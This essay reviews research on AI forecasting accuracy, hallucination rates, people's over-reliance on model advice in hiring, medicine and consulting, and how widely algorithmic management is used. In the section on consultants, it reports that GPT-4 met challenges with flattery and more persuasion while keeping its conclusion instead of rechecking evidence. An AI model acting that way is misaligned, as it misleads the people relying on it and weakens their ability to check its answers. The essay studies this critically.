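The 2026 tests on biological hypotheses and forecasting questions showed that the right correction depends on the kind of question. A forecaster who is well calibrated overall can still be biased on one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that found this with human crowds. Across about a million resolved questions and contracts, forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly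 consequential areas. A model's calibration on elections is therefore weak evidence about its calibration on strikes.

### How often models guess at facts

A system that forecasts well can still invent the facts in its explanation, so factual claims need their own test. The firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, in which models answer thousands of factual questions from memory in fields such as law, health and software. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

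It would be easy to read the first figure as saying that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. The rate actually leaves out every question the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer. If a model gets a share *a* of all questions right and has a hallucination rate of *h*, then

share of its answers that are false = h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a))

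Three invented models show how far the two figures can diverge:

| Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Share of answers given that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 5.9% | 6% |
| 60% | 59% | 23.6% | 28% |
| 30% | 11% | 7.7% | 20% |

The model in the first row guesses far more readily than the one in the last row, but a smaller share of its answers is false because it has learned more facts.

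For questions about well-documented facts, the last column matters most to a manager. When the download log in a leak investigation is inconclusive, it matters more whether the model will report that. The hallucination rate comes closer to measuring this, and the two models differ widely on it, at 59% and 4%. But the test's questions come without documents, so it doesn't show how either model would behave when given a company's log.

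### Grok and the date of the Iran strike

On 25 February 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that it had asked four chatbots to name the day of a hypothetical US strike on Iran, pressing them repeatedly to narrow their answers. xAI's chatbot, Grok, named Saturday 28 February and gave the same date in a later check. Israel and the United States struck Iran that Saturday, and posts claiming that Grok had "predicted" the attack spread within minutes.

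Claude first refused to name a day, on the grounds that any date would be invented, but eventually gave 7 or 8 March. Gemini gave a window from the evening of 4 March to the evening of 6 March. ChatGPT gave 1 March and later changed its answer to 3 March. Together, the four chatbots had named every day from 28 February to 8 March except 2 March, so a strike on any of the other eight days would have given people at least one correct prediction to share.

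Even taken alone, Grok's correct date is modest evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled forecaster would have named the right day one time in four, and someone picking a day at random from a plausible two-week period would have done so one time in 14. The correct date is then 3.5 times as likely with skill as without it. A reader who had put the chance that Grok was skilled at 10% should raise it to 28%, or less given that Grok's answer became famous only because its date matched. The answer also can't get a Brier score, because it didn't include a probability.

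An Israeli defence official told Reuters that planners had set the date weeks in advance, so it was probably a secret fact by the time the newspaper published its test. A leaker's identity is also a secret fact. The newspaper concluded that chatbots give more specific answers under pressure even when events remain uncertain. A security team that keeps asking a model for one name will probably get one, and four models may each give a different name.

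### Questions inside a company

Whether the walkout in the guards' memo will happen is fairly close to a tournament question, because a walkout is a public event, it has a deadline, and reporters would cover it. FutureEval's spring questions included whether OpenAI would file a particular document for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. Anyone could check the answer in the regulator's records. The question "Is this employee a threat?" has no deadline and no agreed outcome. A manager could rewrite it as "Will this employee send a confidential file outside the company by 31 March?", but the company might never find out whether the employee did.

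A company also has few questions on which to check a model's accuracy. Suppose a model gives 80% to events that actually happen 60% of the time. In ten such forecasts, there is about a 17% chance that at least eight of the events happen, which would give the company no reason to doubt the 80%. With 50 forecasts, the chance that at least 40 happen is well below 1%, but few companies have 50 comparable strike threats or solved leaks to score. They could add to these by testing the model on public strikes elsewhere, although it would probably have better information about those than about a private dispute.

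Many company questions are also conditional. For example, a manager may want to know whether guards would walk out if the contractor dismissed the organiser of the vote. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. Experts he consulted thought that models had since improved but were still worse than superforecasters. A new test was under way.

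Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are accurate. If contractors mostly dismiss organisers when relations are already bad, a model may correctly forecast more walkouts after dismissals even though the dismissals cause none of them. The manager needs to know what effect the dismissal would have. The institute is studying causal forecasts with a strategy game, *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which a company cannot do with its guards.

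AI companies might also ask a model how soon AI will reach some dangerous ability. Forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it year after year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one in November. One miss proves little, but years of errors in the same direction suggest that companies should distrust reassuring forecasts about their own technology.

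This is a reason to discount tournament results, but not to prefer a manager's instinct. Harford recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in the research that led to superforecasting, found that political experts were hardly better than chance. Most managers have never had their forecasts scored. A specialised system with a good record is probably a better choice than a manager's instinct on a public question, such as one about a strike, but on a private question it may be impossible to tell which is better.

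### Predicting what one person will do

Vendors sell models that assess individuals directly. In November 2026 the New York start-up millionways launched Thorsten-4, which builds psychological profiles from interviews, emails and chats. The company says it predicts how people will think, decide and act. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) compares the company's claim of 90% accuracy with a review of research on more than 85,000 people, in which counts of the kinds of words people use explained about 5% of the variation in psychological measures. Thorsten-4 may extract more from language than word counts do, but the 90% figure means little unless we know how common the predicted behaviour is. For example, if one employee in a thousand leaks information, a program that labels everyone "not a leaker" is 99.9% accurate.

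*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports the best-known independent test. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 research teams data on thousands of American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the main caregiver had been laid off. The organisers held back some of the answers and scored predictions by how much they reduced squared error compared with guessing the average. For a yes-or-no outcome, this score is the percentage improvement in the Brier score over always giving the base rate.

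The best entries beat predicting the average by about 20% for grades and material hardship, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes, including layoffs. If a fifth of caregivers had been laid off, a 5% improvement would lower the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.152. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best machine learning models. The entries predate modern language models, which can process the full text of an interview or email that a survey would reduce to a few checkboxes. But much of what determines whether someone loses a job, such as a cancelled contract, isn't recorded in any file about that person.

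Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that low accuracy is only one of several recurring faults in systems that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do. Another is that organisations often predict what they can measure instead of what they care about. For instance, a company that wants to find disloyal staff may end up predicting who downloads many files. A decision based on a prediction can also change the outcome.

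*Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results on staff turnover, but for fictional employees. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on IBM's sample file of employee records. The model caught 94% of leavers with 91% precision (positive predictive value), so about one flag in eleven was a false positive. IBM's data scientists made up all 1,470 employees, including the 16% who left, so the test shows that a model can recover patterns from an artificial file. Real people also resign for reasons that invented data may leave out, such as a partner finding work in another city.

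Research on insider risk, the chance that someone with legitimate access will harm the organisation, has the same difficulty because companies seldom share records of real cases. Many researchers use simulated logs from the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Chimera* (2025) used language models to play employees and attackers at three kinds of organisation and logged their activity. Existing detectors averaged 0.99 on the CERT logs but 0.83 on the new ones, on a scale where 1 means catching every attacker with no false positives. Both sets of logs are synthetic, so even the lower score may overstate how well the detectors would work in real cases.

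Simulations can also contain a far larger share of attackers than a real company would. One version of the CERT logs has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 users, and another has five among 4,000. If a detector had the same error rates as the leak-screening tool described earlier, 77% of the people it flagged in the first version would be malicious insiders, compared with 5% in the second. The second version is much closer to what an employer looking for one leaker would face.

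## What experiments show about people who rely on machine advice

In most companies, a person reads a model's output before the company acts on it. That person may catch the model's mistakes or follow them, so the quality of the decision depends on more than the model's accuracy. Researchers study this by giving people good or bad advice from a model and recording what they decide. Many experiments find over-reliance, which means that people follow wrong advice when their own judgment or a check would have done better. Others find that people ignore advice that would have helped them.

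### Forecasting with a chatbot's help

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia, then forecast it again after consulting either their peers or ChatGPT. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* reports that the ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more conservative, and their forecasts improved.

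The article suggests several causes. ChatGPT relies on historical trends and lacks the caution that emotion gives people. The executives may also have treated it as an authority, whereas a group of peers may restrain its most excited member. Research by Chen, a finance researcher at the Darden School of Business, supports the point about trends. Chen found that language models extrapolate too far when they forecast stock returns, even though individual stocks' returns tend to reverse over short periods. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their confidence intervals were too narrow.

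The participants were executives, which is rare in this research. But they all forecast the same share, Nvidia, so the more optimistic group would have been more accurate if the share had done unusually well. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the shift towards optimism than of the loss of accuracy.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) found a benefit from machine advice. In November 2023 they asked 991 people, recruited online, to forecast six numbers for the end of the year, including a stock index, the exchange rate of the rouble and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea. Each person was given one of three chatbots to consult. Two ran on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, one with instructions to reason like a superforecaster and the other with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group's chatbot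 used an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the true number and scaled the errors so they could average them across questions. A lower average means more accurate forecasts.

| Chatbot | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
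| GPT-4-Turbo as superforecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with deliberate biases | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, participants' errors were 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the bad one. This is odd, because the bad assistant's own forecasts were very inaccurate. When the researchers asked it the migrant question directly, its answer was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

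One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the network's computing power), explains part of this. Many people seem to have mistaken the hash rate for Bitcoin's price in dollars, which is a far smaller number. Users of the bad assistant gave much larger answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. When the researchers excluded that question, the good assistant did help more, but they chose to exclude it only after seeing the results.

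Even then, users of the bad assistant did better than the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues think that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may help people reason. Another, simpler reason may be that few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, so the bad assistant's estimate, though 46% too high, could still improve on a wild guess.

This also helps to explain why the two experiments disagree. Nvidia's current share price is a good starting point for forecasting its next one, and executives can look it up themselves, so ChatGPT had little to add and could easily pull their forecasts away from that price. A chatbot can help much more when someone has no idea how many flights there are. The comparison groups differed too. Executives who used ChatGPT were compared with executives who talked to each other, while people who used GPT-4-Turbo were compared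 with people whose chatbot didn't give forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues had no group working without a chatbot, so they can't rule out that all three chatbots made people's forecasts worse.

Machine advice can improve or worsen people's answers to financial questions. On the stock index question, users of either GPT-4-Turbo assistant had smaller errors than the control group. On the rouble question, users of the good assistant did better than the control group and users of the bad one did worse.

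A manager who doesn't know how often strike votes lead to strikes is like the person guessing about flights, and a chatbot may supply a useful base rate. But if the manager already has a figure of 28% from a published count, asking a chatbot for a second opinion and getting a confidently stated 80% could make their estimate less accurate.

A shared assistant can also make a group's combined forecast worse even when it improves its members' individual forecasts. People often combine forecasts by taking the median, which works best when the errors fall in different directions. Leaving out the Bitcoin question, the median forecasts had an average error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 among users of the good assistant, and 0.28 among users of the bad one. Users of the bad assistant had been more accurate individually than the control group, but their errors probably ran in the same direction,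 so taking the median couldn't cancel them. With the Bitcoin question included, their median forecasts were the most accurate of the three groups, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. Even so, a company that asks ten managers for independent forecasts should find out whether they all used the same chatbot.

### Choosing between job applicants

A forecaster eventually learns the true number, but someone who screens job applicants may never find out that a model's recommendations were biased, because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own.

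Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable rounds of screening. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and was included to test whether participants were paying attention.

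Participants first chose candidates without recommendations. In later rounds they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, though the researchers had simulated them. Some recommendations were neutral, others had a moderate racial bias at rates the researchers took from tests of three real language models, and the most extreme favoured a single group every time. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner. The last column is the estimated chance that a participant chose more White candidates than others.

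| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who treated the groups almost equally on their own copied a moderate bias in the recommendations nearly exactly. They followed the recommendations slightly less closely only when the bias was extreme. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the recommendations always favoured non-White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

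The candidates were equally qualified, which makes these results easy to interpret but also limits what they show. When candidates differ little, people can use a recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse candidate. A manager with a strong reason to prefer one applicant might resist the recommendation more. Wilson and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI system's bias.

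The task is otherwise realistic, since recruiters do skim résumés under time pressure. It also resembles choosing whom to lay off from a team of people with similar records. A manager who approves a model's list might review each name carefully and find nothing wrong, because the bias appears only when someone compares the whole list with the people left off it.

### Professionals with flawed advice

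*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

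Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include the three cases where nobody had tampered with the advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it must have averaged about 62% on the other three to reach 76.1% overall. The errors in the advice would then have lowered its accuracy on the altered cases by about 29 points, though the physicians would still have been right in most of them.

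The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice. Whether physicians would be better off with no model at all depends on how often the advice is wrong. Let e be the share of cases with wrong advice. On the assumption above,

accuracy with the model = 90.5% − 28.8 × e

where the second term is in percentage points. Suppose the same physicians would be right 80% of the time by themselves, an invented figure because the trial had no group without a model. Consulting it would then raise their accuracy as long as fewer than about 36% of its recommendations were wrong. In the trial 50% were, which is far more than a company would knowingly accept. But physicians who rarely saw an error might also check less, and the cost of each one would then be higher.

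Another trial did include physicians without a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 50 American physicians either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could use it had access to better answers than their own but gained almost nothing from them. The trial took place in late 2023, according to HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*, and physicians may since have learned to get more out of such models.

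Both trials used cases with a known diagnosis, and physicians see hundreds of patients whose illness later becomes clear. A security manager who reads a model's assessment of an employee has had much less practice with cases whose answer later becomes known. The manager would therefore probably be worse than a physician at spotting flawed advice, though no trial has tested this in the security setting.

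A natural way to check a model's answer is to question the model. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes their findings from the logs of 72 consultants, which contained 4,339 prompts.

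When a consultant asked for a justification, GPT-4 typically replied with more statistics to support its first answer. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances that it was making an effort, but its conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments. This is consistent with the evidence that models tend to agree with their users, because GPT-4 would tell consultants that their assessment was correct while still defending its own recommendation.

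These logs are weaker evidence than the medical trials. They show what GPT-4 wrote, but measuring its effect would require a comparison group that received the same first answer without the later arguments. The size of the study is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, and the 72 may be those among them who tried to check the output. Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the investment question may have no correct answer. If it has none, GPT-4 wasn't necessarily wrong to defend its first recommendation.

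The practical problem exists even when GPT-4 is right. If a manager asks "Are you sure she sent the file?" and the model replies with three more paragraphs without checking another record, the manager has more to read but no new evidence.

### Odd advice after a surprise

People seem more open to strange advice when something has just gone wrong. Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, tested this in three experiments with number puzzles.

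The first experiment included 193 employed people with university degrees. They solved two easy puzzles in which the numbers rose in a regular way, and were told that their answers were right. The third puzzle seemed to follow the same logic, but the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that their answer was wrong. In the fourth puzzle, some participants could click to see a suggestion from an AI tool described as 70% accurate. Judging by participants' remarks in the second experiment, the series was 4, 12, blank, 28, blank. Adding 8 each time gives 20 and 36, but the tool suggested 40 and 36.

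Nobody without the suggestion came up with that answer. Among the 93 people who saw it, 27 adopted it, and only three of those could explain why it might be right. The paper's odds ratios and totals are enough to work out how many people in each group responded in each way:

| Response to the suggestion | After hearing "wrong" (52 people) | After hearing "right" (41 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it without an explanation | 18 (35%) | 6 (15%) |
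| Accepted it with an explanation | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) |
| Rejected it after trying to explain it | 23 (44%) | 12 (29%) |
| Rejected it with little or no thought | 9 (17%) | 22 (54%) |

Hearing that they had been wrong raised the share of people who accepted the suggestion from 17% to 38%. Participants had a financial reason not to accept it blindly, because they expected to lose half of the bonus for a correct answer they couldn't explain. The odds of accepting were about three times as high after people heard they had been wrong, but the group was small and the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.1. The analysis leaves out 39 people who chose not to look at the suggestion, so it probably understates how many people ignore such tools.

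In the second experiment, 50 management students thought aloud as they worked on the same puzzles. Those who had just heard they were wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the tool's answer, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Of the 11 students who accepted the tool's answer, seven spent all their remaining time looking for a reason it was right instead of looking for their own answer. One said, "I became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution."

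The third experiment added evidence that these habits can hurt performance when the suggestion is wrong. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a summary from di Prisco's business school, IESEG, reports that blind reliance was even stronger when the output was clearly wrong or absurd.

A number puzzle differs from a personnel decision because it doesn't involve the participants' colleagues and no one loses a job over the answer. But an unexpected leak could put a security team in much the same position as the participants. Suppose the team was sure that only engineers could open a file, then learns that the leak came from outside engineering. If a model now names someone in the catering department, the team may spend its time working out how that person could have done it, when it would do better to start again from the list of people who had access. A model is also more likely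 to be wrong about an event with few precedents, as IESEG points out, so people may rely on it most when it is least reliable.

### When people reject good advice

In the first puzzle experiment, more than half of the people who had just heard good news dismissed the tool's suggestion with little or no thought. The suggestion was bad, so they were right to dismiss it, but the same habit would have made them dismiss a good one.

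*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, named people's tendency to avoid a model after seeing it make mistakes. In five studies, participants could tie their pay to forecasts from a statistical model or from a person, sometimes themselves. Those who had watched the model forecast were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who had made the same mistake.

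*Algorithm Appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), reports the opposite in six experiments. People made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A manager who thinks a walkout is 30% likely, sees a model's estimate of 80% and settles on 55% has moved half of the way toward the model's estimate, so the manager has given it a weight of 0.5. In experiments, ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This preference faded when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

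The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The people who turned against the algorithm had seen it make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had not. A company that uses a model to forecast sales will see the model's errors every quarter, and its managers may come to distrust it too much. If a company uses a model to identify likely leakers, dismissals and precautions will hide whether those people would have leaked. Managers will rarely learn that the model was wrong, so they will have little chance to develop the same distrust. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, managers will trust models most in decisions where errors stay hidden.

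Both papers tested statistical models, which give forecasts without the fluent arguments a chatbot can add. In the newer puzzle experiments, people reacted in both ways to the same suggestion, depending on whether they had just seen their own method fail.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

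People working with AI tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse at it sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The physicians using GPT-4 fit the second pattern. Most of the experiments predate current language models, so the averages may have changed, but the explanation should still apply.

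Having a person review every output is therefore a poor guarantee of accuracy. If a system has an excellent record of forecasting strikes, a manager's adjustments may make its forecasts worse on the whole. Review is valuable when the question is about a colleague's behaviour and the manager knows things that no file contains. A person can also be necessary for other reasons, such as hearing the employee's side.

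### Which safeguards have worked in tests

Several studies have tried to reduce over-reliance without making people reject good advice. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer is among the best-supported methods. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation right away. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, so a company that adopts one should expect complaints.

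Having people answer before they see a model's advice isn't enough by itself. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price made their own forecasts before consulting ChatGPT, and they still ended up less accurate. But a company that keeps managers' first answers can calculate how much weight they gave the model's advice and, where the outcome becomes known, whether changing their answers helped.

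Explanations have a weaker record, though a sceptical manager would probably ask for them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers from a language model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Wilson and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, depending on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task. Di Prisco and Dello Russo review research suggesting that people tend to use only the parts of an explanation that agree with what they already think.

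In the same experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contained contradictions. Sources therefore look more useful than explanations, since they help readers find out that an answer is wrong. The benefit could shrink at work, where a busy manager may take a link as proof without opening it.

A model's statement of uncertainty can also reduce over-reliance, depending on its wording. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though some over-reliance remained. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that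 wasn't statistically significant.

This remedy works only if the model hedges on the answers that are likely to be wrong. If it hedges everything, people can't tell which answers to check. A wrong name given without a hedge is more misleading with this remedy than without it, because readers have learned to take the absence of a hedge as a good sign. Telling people the tool's overall accuracy doesn't solve this. Participants in the puzzle experiments knew that the tool was right 70% of the time, and one student gave that number as the reason for accepting its answer without looking at the puzzle.

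Training people is popular with employers, but there is little evidence that it works. The physicians in Pakistan still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training, though the course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Wilson and colleagues tried something shorter. Before screening résumés, some of their participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job rose by about 13%. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in their training for hiring. However, the result is uncertain because none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The test also changed which candidates people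 favoured for high-status and low-status jobs, but the researchers don't report that it made people follow the AI any less. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, argues that responsibility shouldn't rest only on the people who use these systems, and that developers need to reduce the bias itself.

Based on the consultants' experience, Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and asking the model for neutral, academic replies. They also suggest "judge agents", other language models that criticise the first one's output. Walsh presents these as the researchers' advice, and the study didn't test them. A judge agent that reads the same file may repeat the first model's errors, so checking outside the chat is more promising. The manager with the memo about the guards could write down a probability before reading it, then call the union and the contractor instead of asking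 the model whether it is sure.

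## How often managers use model advice and how much they check

Experiments can show how people respond to a model's advice, but not how often managers ask for it or how many of them check it before acting, for example by calling the union. To find that out, researchers have to ask managers and workers, or count what happens inside a company. So far they have learned much more about how common the software is than about whether anybody checks its advice.

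### Software that instructs, monitors and evaluates

The best comparison between countries comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. Algorithmic management means using software to do some or all of a manager's tasks. Interviewers telephoned the managers in 2024, and the researchers sampled firms by size and sector, according to Empirical Economics of AI, a site that summarises research. The table gives the share of managers who said their firm had each kind of tool.

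| Kind of tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructing workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

The survey behind these figures covers 15 uses, from allocating shifts to punishing poor performance. Collecting data about workers counts as a use, so a program that only records working hours would qualify. The OECD attributes its high rates to this broad definition and notes that the tools are "not necessarily AI-powered", so the figures don't show that nine in ten American firms let a language model judge their staff.

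Older scoring and scheduling software usually applies a fixed rule or formula, so the same records give the same result, and a manager can check it by checking the records and the formula. A language model writes a new passage each time and can include claims that appear in none of the records, so somebody has to check each claim. The OECD's figures don't separate the two kinds of software, but they show that software for punishing poor performance is fairly rare, at 14% across the six countries, compared with 23% for software that rewards good performance.

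About 60% of managers said that the tools improved their decisions. They attributed this to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy, none of which shows that the decisions were right. However, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. American managers commonly thought that the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. This may reflect differences between the tools used in each country, or only differences in managers' opinions.

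Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. The OECD calls this encouraging, though it wants more research on whether the safeguards work. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, describes the protections as inadequate in its response, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*. The survey can't settle the disagreement, because it counts a written guideline as a safeguard even if nobody follows it.

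Workers are often best placed to notice a false claim that software makes about them, but only if they know about the claim. In a survey of workers in Finland, described by the Brussels think tank FEPS, fewer than half were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt able to influence decisions about algorithms.

### A vendor's poll about chatbots

In 2025, Resume Builder, a company that helps people write résumés, asked 1,342 American managers more directly about AI. It reported that six in ten relied on AI to make decisions about the people they managed. Of those who did, 78% used it for raises, 77% for promotions, 66% for layoffs and 64% for dismissals. More than one in five frequently let AI make the final decision without human input.

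Those percentages cover only managers who use AI in this way. HR Dive also describes the six in ten as the share who use AI at work at all, 94% of whom use it for decisions about the people they manage. Under either description, the 64% for dismissals is between 36% and 38% of all the managers polled.

Most of these managers were using language models. The Hill's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs* reports that 53% of the AI users mainly used ChatGPT and nearly 30% Microsoft's Copilot. The poll is therefore closer to the subject than the OECD's survey, but it is much weaker evidence. The company behind it serves job seekers and gains publicity from striking figures. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points, but a large sample doesn't help if the managers who answered are unusual. "Using AI to determine" a dismissal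 could also mean anything from asking ChatGPT to tidy the wording of a letter to asking it whom to dismiss. The law firm Proskauer's *Survey of Managers Highlights The Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025) introduces the results with "if a recent survey is to be believed", which seems about right. The poll shows that some managers admit to the practice, but it can't establish what share of American managers do it.

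More than seven in ten of those using AI to manage people were confident that it makes fair decisions, but only 32% had received formal training in using it ethically. It is still worrying that at least 38% must have been confident without this training.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, some supervisors used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask staff in real time why their efficiency had dropped. At one company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. We can't tell from interviews how many similar forecasts went unchecked.

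### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Records of what people do can avoid some of the problems with asking them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues used company records to study how work at Anthropic had changed in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026). According to a detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), they combined employment and AI-use records with calendars, staff surveys, Slack activity and interviewers' scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees.

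Much of the study concerns agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps. By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees run themselves, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The researchers estimated that each person worked 40 hours a week, so the ratio implies 240 agent hours a week for the average employee. This is possible because one person can run several agents at once. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one. The agents' total excludes waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones.

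The researchers also estimated how long each employee would need to read everything their agents wrote. They counted the output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

hours of reading = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60) = tokens / 20,000

Even non-technical staff would need half of their working week to read all the model output. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the weekly hours this would take for four groups of departments. The last column shows how much of the output someone could read in one eight-hour day a week.

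| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Share readable in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 67% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 31% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 19% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 2% |

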